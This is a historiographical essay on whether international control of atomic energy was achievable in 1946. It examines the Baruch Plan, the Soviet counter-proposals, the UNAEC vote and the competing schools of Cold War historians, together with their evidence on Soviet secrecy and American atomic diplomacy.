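# Could international control of atomic energy have been achieved in 1946? The historians' dispute and its evidence

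## The 1946 proposals and the question historians dispute

In the 1940s, international control of atomic energy meant placing atomic energy, or at least the parts of it that a state could use to make bombs, under international agreement and supervision. The United States proposed such a plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed a different one, and it went on to reject the American terms. The two governments never agreed. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, ending the atomic monopoly, the four years in which only the United States had the weapon.

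Historians still disagree about whether the negotiators could have succeeded. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "succeeded" can mean several things.

Every proposal reflected the fact that the plants that make fuel for peaceful atomic power are, for most of the process, the same plants that make the explosive for a bomb. A treaty that only banned bombs would therefore leave each country with most of what it needed to build them. The diplomats argued mostly about how to deal with those plants, and in what order.

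### From Hiroshima to the United Nations

The United States dropped the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 15 November President Truman met the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, his partners in the wartime bomb project, and the three called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. They also said they would withhold information on industrial uses until safeguards existed, because much of it would be just as useful for making bombs.

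The Soviet Union joined the talks a month later, when James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, took the proposal to Moscow and met the British and Soviet foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Vyacheslav Molotov. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, the Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda and then surprised Byrnes by agreeing to nearly everything. Molotov insisted only that the new commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Department of State's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) record that Byrnes accepted this on 23 December. This was a large change because each of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) had a veto, while the General Assembly decided by majority and most of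 its members were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union.

The ministers published their agreement on 27 December 1945, and on 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) without a dissenting vote. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. The Assembly asked it for proposals on four matters: the exchange of scientific information, control to ensure peaceful use, the elimination of atomic weapons from national armaments, and safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that kept their word. The commission was to proceed in separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. The Assembly did not specify whether eliminating weapons or establishing safeguards came first, so both sides could later claim to be following its instructions.

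### The terms of the three proposals

Byrnes had meanwhile asked Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to lead a committee on the American position. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientific advisers to the President; General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. They passed the drafting to five consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The central idea came largely from one of the five, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) offered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* as "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build". It soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

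The consultants did not think that a promise to outlaw the bomb, policed by inspectors, would hold. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own and run the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to the plants that made explosive material. Nations and private firms would keep the rest, including small reactors unsuited to bomb-making and most research. Because no nation could lawfully have a plant that made explosive material, finding one would be enough to prove a violation. This would make inspection much easier than under a simple ban, where inspectors would have to work out what a national plant was for.

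Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes on 17 March 1946 with a covering letter about the order of events, which the committee called stages. It sketched four steps in the release of American knowledge:

- During the United Nations debates, the United States would release only what delegates needed in order to judge whether the plan could work. The committee reckoned that this might save a well-equipped country as much as a year out of five in building a bomb.
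- Once the Authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining science.
- When it was ready to run plants, it would receive the industrial know-how.
- The design of the bomb itself would come last.

Control over physical things would move in a similar order, from raw materials to production plants to explosives. The committee declined to say when the United States would stop making bombs. The plan required manufacture to end "at some stage", but not when negotiations began or when the Authority began operating. The consultants had also left out any scheme of punishment. According to the Department of Energy history, they did so deliberately because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

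Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a seventy-five-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present an American plan to the UNAEC. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that Baruch resented the publication of the report because it threatened to make him a mere "messenger boy". After some weeks of argument, he still kept most of its substance. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an Authority with "managerial control or ownership" of all dangerous atomic activities and the power to inspect and license all others.

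Baruch added punishment for violations. He listed five offences, among them illegal possession of a bomb, seizure of one of the Authority's plants and wilful interference with its work, and he wanted penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". Under the United Nations Charter, any permanent member could veto a penalty against itself, so Baruch asked for an exception confined to this subject: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

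Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate system of control had been agreed *and* "put into effective operation", with punishments in place. Summaries tend to loosen this condition; Wu, for example, writes that both steps would follow once the Authority was established. The Authority's survey of the world's uranium, however, was to be among its earliest tasks. Soviet territory might therefore be open to foreign geologists while the United States still held its bombs, and this order of events affected the safety of the two countries very differently.

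Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that started instead with a ban on atomic weapons. Its parties would promise never to use them and to prohibit their production and storage. They would destroy all stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and pass laws to punish violators within six months. Gromyko repeated these terms at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), and a newspaper report from June 1946, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, gives the same two periods. Some later writers give six months as the deadline for destroying the bombs, apparently because they confused the two clauses. Under Article 6 of the draft, the three months would have started only after the Security Council had approved the treaty and all five permanent members had ratified it.

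The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so it alone would have had to destroy any. Gromyko's proposal left open what the country would receive in exchange. He called for one committee to study ways of making states comply, including sanctions, and another on the exchange of scientific information, and he insisted that the veto stay as it was. Wu quotes the political scientist Joseph Nogee's judgment that this was "no plan at all" but a few principles, with the form of control deliberately left vague. In the 1948 debate, Gromyko defended his position by arguing that control needs a purpose, and that inspectors had nothing to enforce until states had prohibited the weapon.

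### The vote of 30 December 1946

In July Gromyko told the Commission that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then turned to whether control was technically feasible, a question on which they had some hope of agreeing. Their scientific committee reported in the autumn that it had found no scientific reason to think control was technically infeasible. It took no position on whether control was politically feasible, and the Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the information behind them, most of it American, was incomplete.

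On 5 December Baruch proposed a resolution containing the main American terms and pressed for a decision before the end of the year. Kihss (1946) covered the last session for the *New York Herald Tribune* in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Gromyko, who had taken no part in the debate since 17 December, spoke first and asked his colleagues to go through the American resolution point by point, but they declined. At 3.27 p.m. on 30 December the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands.

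The Commission approved the report on 30 December. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reported in a cablegram sent at 6.25 that evening that the Commission had approved it "to-day". Many accounts, including the Department of Energy history, date the vote to 31 December, the deadline for sending the report to the Security Council, which Baruch's motion mentioned.

Other accounts place the vote in the Security Council, a worse mistake because it changes the meaning of the abstention. The Soviet Union could have vetoed the report in the Council, but it had no veto in the Commission, so Gromyko could let the majority approve the report there without giving anything up. The Council took up the report early in 1947. The United Nations record of its meeting on 14 February contains the complaint that the proposals were one-sided and arose from a wish to give one country a monopoly on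 atomic energy production. In March the Council sent the matter back to the Commission. In the summer of 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the Commission's reports.

The ten votes did not bind any government. The Commission had adopted only recommendations for a treaty that nobody had yet drafted. Truman nevertheless told his negotiator, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, that "our proposal" had been accepted.

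It is harder to judge how far apart the two sides still were. Kihss thought the veto over punishments was the only major difference left, and Gromyko agreed that day that inspectors could operate by majority rule, with no veto over their daily work. But the Australian Delegation to the United Nations reported two further objections from the same speech. Gromyko wanted the control system placed under the Security Council, and he still wanted the bomb prohibited first, so his position on the order of steps was about the same in December as in June.

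The Commission went on meeting, with less and less to discuss, until the General Assembly agreed to suspend its work in November 1949.

### What "achievable" could mean

The question of whether the two governments could have achieved international control in 1946 combines four separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

*Did Washington want its offer accepted?* The answer depends on what Truman, Byrnes, Baruch and the military chiefs intended. A government may make an offer because it hopes the other side will accept, or because a refusal would make the other side look bad, and its officials may want different outcomes.

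Historians dispute whether Stalin would have accepted any offer of international control. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, but that does not show how Stalin would have responded to better terms or an earlier approach.

*Would the United States Senate have consented?* A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Baruch told the UNAEC that his offer was subject to American "constitutional processes". Congress seemed cautious. According to Wu, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing only after Baruch pledged in writing that he would neither sign a treaty nor release information unless safeguards were in place, and that Congress would have to approve any agreement. Six weeks after Baruch's speech, Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that forbade the exchange of information on industrial uses with any foreign country until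 Congress had declared that effective safeguards existed. The same Act provided that a properly approved international agreement would override it. Historians have paid less attention to this question than to the two about intentions, perhaps because the Senate never considered a treaty.

An agreement might not have lasted. Baruch wanted the Authority's plants spread around the world, so each great power would have had some on its territory. He estimated that whoever seized one could have a bomb in a year. A treaty signed in 1947 would have faced the Berlin blockade the next year.

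A "no" to one of these questions does not settle whether international control was achievable. An offer that its makers hoped to see refused can still be accepted, and they may then find it awkward to withdraw. A sincere offer can also fail because it is so badly designed that no rival would accept it.

For this reason a historian can answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another without contradiction, and the Department of Energy history comes close to doing so. It treats the American offer as real policy, under which the United States would give up its bombs only in return for adequate controls. It also concludes that the Soviet Union never meant to negotiate seriously or to abandon its own bomb project. It cites a private talk in 1946 in which a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies free of outside control. But Sobolev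 was speaking about the Baruch Plan, months after Gromyko had rejected it, and an American wrote the conversation down. The talk is fair evidence of the Soviet attitude to that plan, but rather weak evidence that the Soviet Union would have refused every possible offer.

### The three schools

Writers on the Cold War usually sort its historians into three schools, and the same labels apply to the dispute about 1946. Crockatt (1989), in *The United States and the Cold War 1941-53*, dates the schools roughly to the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, but warns that historians within each school disagreed and that the older views persisted.

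The *orthodox account*, dominant among American historians in the 1950s, held that American policy was a necessary response to a Soviet threat. Some of these historians attributed the threat to communist ideology. Others, the "realists", saw a Soviet search for security as well as ideology, and criticised the moralising style of American diplomacy while accepting that the threat was real. Orthodox historians blame Soviet secrecy and ambition for the failure to agree on international control of atomic energy.

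The *revisionist account* took shape with William Appleman Williams's *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy* (1959) and gained its audience during the Vietnam War. Williams argued that the United States had started the Cold War in its search for foreign markets, and that Soviet aims were limited and defensive. Other revisionists put more weight on Truman's personality or on anti-communism. According to Crockatt, they share the belief that American actions brought on the conflict and that it was avoidable. Revisionists hold that American policy caused the failure of international control of atomic energy, either through the pressure of the atomic monopoly or through terms that Moscow could not accept.

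The *post-revisionist account* dates from John Lewis Gaddis's *The United States and the Origins of the Cold War* (1972). Post-revisionists draw on a wider range of documents and prefer several causes to one. They differ over blame. Gaddis assigned the larger share to the Soviet Union, while Daniel Yergin criticized Truman for abandoning cooperation. In the atomic dispute, the label refers more narrowly to the view that international control failed mainly because of mutual fear and conflicting security needs, whatever either government intended.

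### When the evidence opened

None of these schools had all the evidence when it began, though the public texts were available from the start. The Government Printing Office sold the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to the public for twenty cents, and newspapers covered the UNAEC closely.

Participants began publishing memoirs in the late 1940s, with Byrnes's among the first in 1947. They wrote what they wanted on record, and their accounts did not always agree. Truman and Baruch, for instance, later differed over how much authority Baruch had to shape the American plan.

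American government files opened mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, official historians of the American atomic programme, published their detailed account of these years in 1962. The State Department printed the main diplomatic papers for 1946 in 1972, and the Freedom of Information Act brought out more from 1974. For the spring of 1946 alone, the Department of State's *United States policy at the United Nations* lists notes of private talks among Baruch's staff, a memorandum from Baruch to Truman, and letters to Baruch from General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz. Williams had published his book more than a decade before most of this was in print, so the revisionist case predates the release of most of these files, though later revisionists made heavy use of them.

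Soviet files stayed closed for much longer. Crockatt, writing in 1989, expected the gap on the Soviet side to last for the foreseeable future. The Soviet Union dissolved two years later, and historians began to see some of its records, though far from all. Even an open file can reveal little about what Moscow wanted. For example, in a Soviet telegram of December 1946, translated in the digital archive of the Wilson Center (1946), a research institute in Washington, Gromyko forwarded to his ministry a text by Baruch that he had received in New York.

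## The argument from Soviet secrecy in speeches and memoirs

With the Soviet files closed, anyone trying to explain the failure in the 1940s and 1950s had to rely on what officials had said in public and what they later remembered. Out of this material some of the American participants, and the orthodox historians after them, built an argument about the kind of state Stalin ran:

1. Control of atomic energy needs foreign inspectors or managers on Soviet soil.
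2. Stalin's rule depended on keeping foreigners out and information in.
3. So his government could not have accepted any control that would work.

If this closed-society argument is right, Stalin would have refused every workable plan, not only the Baruch Plan, and the long quarrels over the veto, the punishments and the stages made no difference to the outcome.

### Oppenheimer's article of 1948

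Oppenheimer, the physicist behind the idea of an international Authority, gave the fullest version of this argument by a participant. His *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948) called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part" of any true explanation of the failure, and traced that non-cooperation to the way the Soviet state worked. Some critics of the American plan wanted a milder arrangement in which states would outlaw atomic weapons and admit a modest force of inspectors. Oppenheimer thought this might have been enough with a different rival, but Soviet practice involved secrecy and police control even in matters unrelated to atomic energy, and the American plan required the opposite.

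Cooperation would therefore have required the Soviet Union to reverse past policy and give up parts of its political theory, a much larger change than the plan asked of Americans. Oppenheimer believed that American policy rested on this view from the start, and that its makers saw in atomic energy a chance "to cause a decisive change in the whole trend of Soviet policy". This is awkward for the orthodox account, because if the Americans meant the plan to open up the Soviet Union, Stalin did not have to be unusually suspicious to see it as a threat to the way he governed. His refusal becomes easier to predict, but the men who made the offer also knew they were asking for what the Soviets were least likely to give.

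Oppenheimer did not put all the blame on Moscow. He recalled two doubts from the summer of 1945. Soviet policy might already have hardened into almost total non-cooperation, as the difficulties of working together during the war suggested, and the United States, Britain and Canada might have made their own willingness to cooperate look doubtful by building the bomb without their Soviet ally. He thought both doubts called for early talks between heads of state, and that the governments had hurt their chances of a real understanding by leaving the matter to the United Nations. Wu likewise identified American inattention to Soviet requirements as one of the distinctive features of the negotiations. Oppenheimer also conceded that Americans would give up their military advantage "only reluctantly", and that they would have liked the rest of the world to be glad that they alone had the bomb.

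Oppenheimer still doubted that a quicker or more generous offer would have succeeded, though he added that only a historian with full access to Soviet decisions could begin to judge. He had no such access himself and, like everyone else, inferred Soviet motives from behaviour. He was a witness to American motives, and much of his testimony embarrassed his own side, which makes it more believable. According to the Global Governance Forum, the article began as a speech to military and foreign service officers in Washington in September 1947. Such listeners hardly needed persuading that the Soviet Union was secretive, but they may have been less comfortable with his remarks about American reluctance. In another speech, *The Open Mind*, Oppenheimer said that an "uneasy conscience" remained despite the excellence of the American proposals.

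### Memoirs and the first histories

Most of the American memoirs came much later than Byrnes's. Truman's appeared in 1955 and 1956, Baruch's account of his public career in 1960, and Acheson's *Present at the Creation* in 1969. By then the Soviet Union had its own bombs and the United States had fought a war in Korea. All these men had helped make or present the offer, and all were writing for readers who knew it had failed. A writer in that position easily comes to see the failure as inevitable, especially if the alternative is that he made a mistake.

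Truman and Baruch both knew the plan at first hand, yet they disagreed even about Baruch's authority over it. Neither had comparable knowledge of the discussions in Moscow. Their memoirs are useful evidence of what they saw and how they wanted to explain it, but they cannot show how Stalin would have responded to another offer.

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945 Truman told Stalin about the bomb, and Byrnes and others later reported that Stalin seemed indifferent. The sociologist Edward Shils, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), took this as support for his theory that the Soviet leaders did not grasp the bomb's importance. But Stalin would have seemed much the same if he had already known about the bomb and wanted to hide that knowledge, so even an accurate memory of his manner does not show the reason for it.

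Hewlett and Anderson had better material for their official history because they could use the American government's own files. The Department of Energy history, which draws on their volume, bases the argument from Soviet secrecy on private records as well as speeches. Its main evidence is Sobolev's private remark about outside control to Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay in October 1946. Lindsay concluded that an end to American bomb production would "in no way induce the Russians to accept" inspection. He also doubted that two such systems of government could reach any general understanding based on trust.

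A private remark is better evidence than a speech, since the speaker is not performing for the public, but Lindsay's conclusion went far beyond the remark. He predicted the response to a concession that Washington never made, and generalised from one diplomat to a whole system of government. The same history cites a report from the American embassy in Moscow that the Soviet side showed no intention of abandoning its own "gigantic atomic research project". That is true, but the United States also kept making bombs while offering to give them up, so continuing the project does not by itself show that the Soviet side was unwilling to negotiate.

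Like the official history, which appeared at about the same time, Joseph Nogee's *Soviet Policy towards International Control of Atomic Energy* (1961) was written without Soviet files, so it had to start from the Soviet Union's public conduct. Nogee judged Gromyko's first proposal to be "no plan at all", and the published text supports this judgment. The motive is harder to infer. A government might offer a vague plan because it wanted no control, had not made up its mind, or hoped to see the American bombs destroyed before it discussed the rest.

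### How much inspection did control need?

By the summer of 1947 the American and Soviet governments both accepted that control would require admitting foreigners, but they disagreed about how many, where and for how long. Gromyko's proposals of 11 June provided for periodic international inspections, normally of plants that governments had declared, and special investigations where there were grounds for suspicion. The majority in the UNAEC wanted an international agency to manage the dangerous plants, and it wanted inspectors who could search for hidden ones.

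Shils gave two reasons why the Soviet version would not have caught a cheat. Inspectors who normally saw only declared plants would have little chance to become suspicious of other sites. They also could not rely on the accounts, because nobody could measure exactly how much material extracting and separating atomic fuel should yield. A government could therefore divert some of it and still present figures that matched its stocks.

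To make control less intrusive, a group of scientists in Chicago proposed that every country give up large-scale atomic power for the time being, so that there would be no civilian plants to divert material from. Shils replied that inspectors would still have to survey the country from the air and watch the mines, and the Soviet Union had already refused an international survey of its uranium.

So control did need foreign inspectors, and it plausibly needed them to have wide powers. But Oppenheimer's remark about a different rival implies that the amount of inspection needed depended on how open the country already was, as well as on technical matters. Inspectors get a good deal of unofficial help in a country where newspapers print what they like, foreigners live in the towns and scientists talk to colleagues abroad. Soviet secrecy therefore led others to demand more inspection and made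 Moscow less willing to tolerate it. This is probably the best point in the orthodox case.

### Did Stalin's rule depend on keeping foreigners out?

Shils thought that it did, or at least that Stalin's circle believed so. In his account, the Soviet leaders were revolutionaries who distrusted foreigners and feared their own citizens. Soviet living standards were low, and the government told its people that life elsewhere was worse. But millions of Soviet soldiers had seen foreign countries during the war, which undermined this claim, and the government responded with an energetic campaign against Western influence. Inspectors would carry information out of the country and might bring some in just by being there. Shils suspected that the leaders' fear of unrest mattered more than any actual danger of it.

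The campaign against Western influence was public and fits the closed-society argument well, but Shils inferred the fears behind it. He also gave other explanations for the Soviet attitude, with different implications. One was military. He wrote that the Soviet Union regarded the "iron curtain" against foreign observers as one of its most important defensive weapons.

Another explanation was ignorance. In Shils's theory, the Soviet leaders did not believe what American newspapers printed about the bomb, and suspected a hoax even when the Americans tested bombs in front of observers at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. They may also have reasoned that no government would offer to surrender a weapon as powerful as the Americans described. If Shils was right, better information might have changed their minds, and their refusal in 1946 did not follow from the nature of the regime. But his theory has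 not held up well, because a government that thought the bomb unimportant would hardly have run a crash programme to build one.

Time magazine, reporting on the deadlock of 1946, described the Soviet objection as a defence of national sovereignty. In March 1947 Gromyko denounced international management as an attempt by American capitalism to dominate Soviet economic life. The Soviet delegates did not give fear of their own citizens or fear of attack as their main reason, but their speeches are weak evidence on whether either fear was behind the objection. A Soviet diplomat was unlikely to announce that his government feared its own people or that its factories were easy to bomb, and he would have talked about sovereignty in either case.

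### Did it rule out every agreement?

Secrecy might have been very valuable to Stalin without being beyond price. If it was beyond price, Soviet delegates should have refused foreign inspection consistently. They did not. Shils traced their statements over about a year:

- In October 1946, when other delegates asked who would conduct a worldwide inventory of uranium and thorium, Gromyko replied that national control was sufficient.
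- On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist, Hugh Baillie, that "a strong international control is needed".
- On 18 February 1947 Gromyko submitted twelve amendments to the UNAEC's report. One of them called for international inspection, supervision and even management of existing plants as soon as a convention came into force.
- On 5 March he attacked international management as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", but he still accepted inspection.
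- On 11 June he presented the Soviet inspection scheme, and on 5 September he answered British questions about it.

Shils thought that the Soviet delegates were waiting for instructions from superiors who had not yet made up their minds. One delegate agreed to take a question about the inspectors' nationality in writing, apparently hoping to hear from Moscow in the meantime, but four days later he ruled it out of order. A less charitable reader could say that the concessions carried no risk, because the delegates knew that the majority would find them inadequate. Shils himself doubted that Moscow believed its June scheme would be effective.

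The majority did little to find out. In August 1947 Gromyko showed some interest in quotas for distributing atomic plants among countries, and asked the other delegates to look for points of agreement. Instead, they passed a resolution rejecting his proposals. Shils called this an opportunity they should have taken, though it would probably have come to nothing. He also blamed the Americans for never working out a compressed timetable, under which they would give up their bombs while other countries came under control.

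These statements of 1946 and 1947 therefore do not show that the Soviet government refused all foreign inspection on principle. But they also contain no offer to let inspectors search freely for hidden plants, the part of inspection that would have made control work. The orthodox conclusion may be right, but the fact that Moscow valued secrecy is not enough to establish it.

### Blackett's military explanation

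The British physicist and former naval officer Patrick Blackett argued in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948) that a weaker state would have been secretive whatever its form of government. The book is better known for its claim that the bombing of Hiroshima was directed partly at the Soviet government.

The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), a review of the book, sets out his reasoning. Bombing had only a limited effect on Germany and Japan, and atomic bombs would not be decisive against a country as large as the Soviet Union, so the American offer to give them up was less generous than it looked. In return the Americans wanted inspection rights that would reveal where Soviet munitions factories were and so make bombing of any kind easier. They also gave no guarantee about the stages, and might put off disposing of their own bombs indefinitely. On this view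 secrecy was a fairly cheap form of defence.

The American physicist William Fowler (1949) quoted Blackett's conclusion that each side had put forward "proposals appropriate to their own interests". The United States and the Soviet Union were in such different strategic positions that neither could accept the other's terms. Blackett did not think Moscow wanted war. In a passage quoted in Hansen's *Fear and the Bomb* (1949), he wrote that the Soviet leaders had "much to gain and little to lose" by delaying a clash. A government that wants to delay a clash until it catches up has a clear reason to hide its factories.

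Many reviewers were hostile. *The Bomb and Blackett* (1949), an academic review article, accused Blackett of letting his political sympathies warp his reasoning. His sympathies were plain, but they have no bearing on whether inspection would have revealed targets, which it obviously would have.

A more serious difficulty with Blackett's argument is that he thought bombing did not decide wars. According to Fowler, he pointed out that the Allies had dropped more than a million tons of ordinary bombs on Germany without breaking its morale or production, and he reckoned one atomic bomb as equal to two thousand tons. On those figures, Germany withstood the equivalent of more than five hundred atomic bombs. If the Soviet Union could survive as much, a map of its factories would have been a less valuable secret than he claimed.

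The argument from secrecy is stronger without Blackett's low opinion of the bomb. The Spectator's reviewer, who shared his doubts about the more extreme claims for the bomb, thought the Soviet Union was safe behind its own borders "except against bombing", and that Blackett greatly overestimated how many atomic bombs it would take to matter. The reviewer suggested that two or three in German hands might have prevented the Normandy landings, which depended on bringing supplies through one small area. If he was right, the Soviet Union had good reason to hide the location of its factories, but the Americans also had a stronger case for strict inspection, because a cheat would need to hide only a handful of bombs rather than hundreds.

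### A fixed trait or a response to weakness?

The two explanations are compatible, and Shils held versions of both, but it matters which counted for more. If secrecy was mainly a response to American superiority, a different offer, such as one to destroy the American bombs sooner, might have reduced the need for it. If the regime needed secrecy in order to govern, hardly any change of terms would have helped.

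Oppenheimer's complaint about wartime cooperation concerns a period before anyone had an atomic bomb, so the atomic monopoly cannot have created Soviet secrecy. The monopoly may have made that secrecy worse, but a government that had just survived a German invasion also had military reasons for caution before Hiroshima.

Historians can learn more from what the Soviet government hid than from the fact that it kept secrets. Both sides kept atomic secrets, and Congress passed a law to protect the American ones, so secrecy about bombs is not unique to closed societies. Blackett's explanation fits hiding the location of a munitions factory, but not hiding other countries' standard of living from Soviet citizens, since no bomber crew could use that information. This wider secrecy is good evidence that the regime also had domestic reasons, but it does not prove that those reasons decided Soviet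 policy on atomic inspection. To establish that, historians would need to know what Soviet officials told one another, and Stalin's instructions to his negotiators would be better evidence than any speech.

If weakness was the main cause of Soviet secrecy, Moscow should have become more willing to admit inspectors as it caught up. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union roughly equalled the United States in nuclear weapons, and American satellites were photographing its bases, exposing much of what Blackett thought it was protecting. Yet the arms agreements of 1972 relied on satellites and other remote methods, not inspectors on the ground. Moscow agreed to regular American inspections of missile sites only in the treaty of December 1987 on intermediate-range missiles, when Mikhail Gorbachev was already loosening censorship at home. The delay favours the domestic explanation, but not conclusively,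 because satellites had also made inspectors less necessary and Gorbachev's Soviet Union is an imperfect guide to Stalin's.

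## American records of 1945 and the use of the bomb as leverage

Revisionist historians attribute the failure to Washington rather than to Soviet secrecy, and many of them start with the bombing of Japan, ten months before Baruch's speech. They argue that if American leaders already valued the bomb as a way to pressure Stalin, the same government is unlikely to have made an honest offer to give it up the following summer.

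### From Blackett to Alperovitz

Blackett made this case early, in a 1948 book that called the bombing "the first major operation of the cold diplomatic war". He argued mainly from dates. Stalin had promised to enter the war against Japan within three months of Germany's surrender, which meant by about 8 August 1945. The Americans did not plan to land in Japan until 1 November. If they only wanted to avoid the losses of an invasion, they could have waited a few weeks to see whether the Soviet attack brought a surrender. They bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and Blackett inferred that they wanted Japan to surrender before the Soviet Union could claim much of a share in the victory.

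The dates also fit the simpler explanation that the Americans may simply have used the bomb as soon as they could. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), a collection of declassified documents, includes an April 1945 report in which General Groves forecast that the first bomb would be ready about 1 August. Cables from the Pacific show that bad weather then delayed the mission.

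The American historian Gar Alperovitz had American files to work from, which Blackett did not. By his own count, his *Atomic Diplomacy: Hiroshima and Potsdam* (1965) contains about 1,400 references. He published new editions in 1985 and 1994, then a much longer book written with seven collaborators. According to *The Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2007), a review essay, the longer book basically repeats the earlier thesis.

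In Alperovitz's account, Truman confronted Moscow over Poland in April 1945 and then held back for some months, because he and his advisers expected the bomb to strengthen his hand. The account contains three claims, and a historian can accept any one of them without the others:

- Truman put off meeting Stalin until scientists had tested the bomb.
- He used it on Japan at least partly to impress Moscow.
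- His government then tried to extract concessions with it.

Critics soon attacked Alperovitz's handling of his documents. Robert Maddox, another American historian, examined seven revisionist books in *The New Left and the Origins of the Cold War* (1973) and accused all of them of misusing sources. He made eighteen specific charges against Alperovitz. Hammond pointed out in *Revisionism Reconsidered* that Alperovitz replied to only four, though he may have lacked space for more. Hammond had already independently found the same faults in *Atomic Diplomacy*: quotations out of context, quotations that omitted the parts that went against the argument, and misleading summaries. He also thought that some of Maddox's points were nit-picking and that a few were wrong. Maddox did not soften his view, and in an interview with Fic in *Hiroshima Revisionism* he called revisionism about Hiroshima "the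 greatest hoax in American history".

Hammond added that such errors leave a thesis unproved but don't make it false, which seems right. The errors matter less now than they did in 1973, because anyone can read most of the disputed documents without relying on Alperovitz's quotations.

### The delay before Potsdam

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, supervised the bomb project and kept a diary that historians on every side quote. On 14 May 1945 he told McCloy, his assistant secretary, that the United States "held all the cards" in dealing with Moscow, because the Soviets needed American help and industry and the Americans would soon have a unique weapon. The next day he wondered whether the bomb, which he called the "master card", would be ready when Truman met Stalin in July.

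Truman took a similar view. On 21 May he told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he wanted to delay the meeting until July, when scientists would have tested the bomb. Stimson noted on 6 June that the President had postponed it on purpose to allow more time. The test took place in New Mexico on 16 July, and the conference opened at Potsdam, outside Berlin, the next day.

Decent evidence therefore supports the claim about delay, but Burr notes that historians as far apart as Maddox and the revisionist Gabriel Kolko deny that Truman chose the date to intimidate Stalin. They may be right about the motive even if Truman did wait for the test. He was about to discuss the war against Japan with an ally whose help he had been seeking, and a working bomb would affect how much he needed that help. During the conference he had Stimson ask General Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, whether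 Soviet entry into the war was still necessary, and Marshall was not sure. Truman could have wanted to know whether he still needed Soviet help before he bargained, even if he did not plan to threaten anyone.

### Why Truman bombed Japan

Stimson gave the official explanation in *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb* (1947), calling the bombing "our least abhorrent choice". Alperovitz argued against this explanation largely by elimination, reasoning that if American leaders knew they could end the war without the bomb, they must have had another reason for using it.

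Alperovitz's evidence includes intercepted Japanese cables of July 1945, in which the foreign minister sought Soviet help in ending the war. He also cites the acting Secretary of State, Joseph Grew, who advised Truman to declare that Japan could keep its emperor. Alperovitz believes senior officials expected such a promise, combined with a Soviet declaration of war, to make Japan surrender. Truman's private journal from Potsdam, which came to light some years after his death, gives this some support, since he wrote that Soviet entry would finish Japan.

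An argument by elimination works only if the officials were fairly confident in the alternatives, and the records do not show that they were. In June an army planner called the end of the war "unpredictable". Several historians, including Bernstein, read the later intercepts as proof that Tokyo was still far from surrender. In one intercept, the Japanese foreign minister said that the emperor was not seeking anything like unconditional surrender. Even if Truman should have tried the alternatives, it does not follow that he thought they would work and bombed Japan for another reason.

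Truman denied the charge. In notes for an off-the-record speech to journalists in December 1945, reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, he wrote that his decision "had nothing to do with Russia, or Britain or Germany". This is weak evidence, because he had an obvious interest in saying so and may have meant only that the decision was separate from the business of the Potsdam conference, which concerned those same countries.

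Concern about the Soviet Union affected at least one decision about targets, the decision to spare Kyoto, Japan's old capital. Stimson, who wanted the city off the list, told Truman on 24 July that destroying it might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against Russia after the war. By Stimson's account, Truman agreed emphatically. Truman wrote in his journal the next day about hitting soldiers and sailors rather than women and children, so the two men may have had different reasons for sparing the city.

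The historian Barton Bernstein (1975) took a middle position in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*. He argued that the main purpose of using the bomb was to end the war quickly, and that impressing the Soviet Union was secondary. Truman inherited Roosevelt's assumption that the bomb was a legitimate weapon and never questioned it. By the time Groves briefed him in April, thirteen days into his presidency, the plans for using the bomb were well advanced, and Groves's report named Japan as the target.

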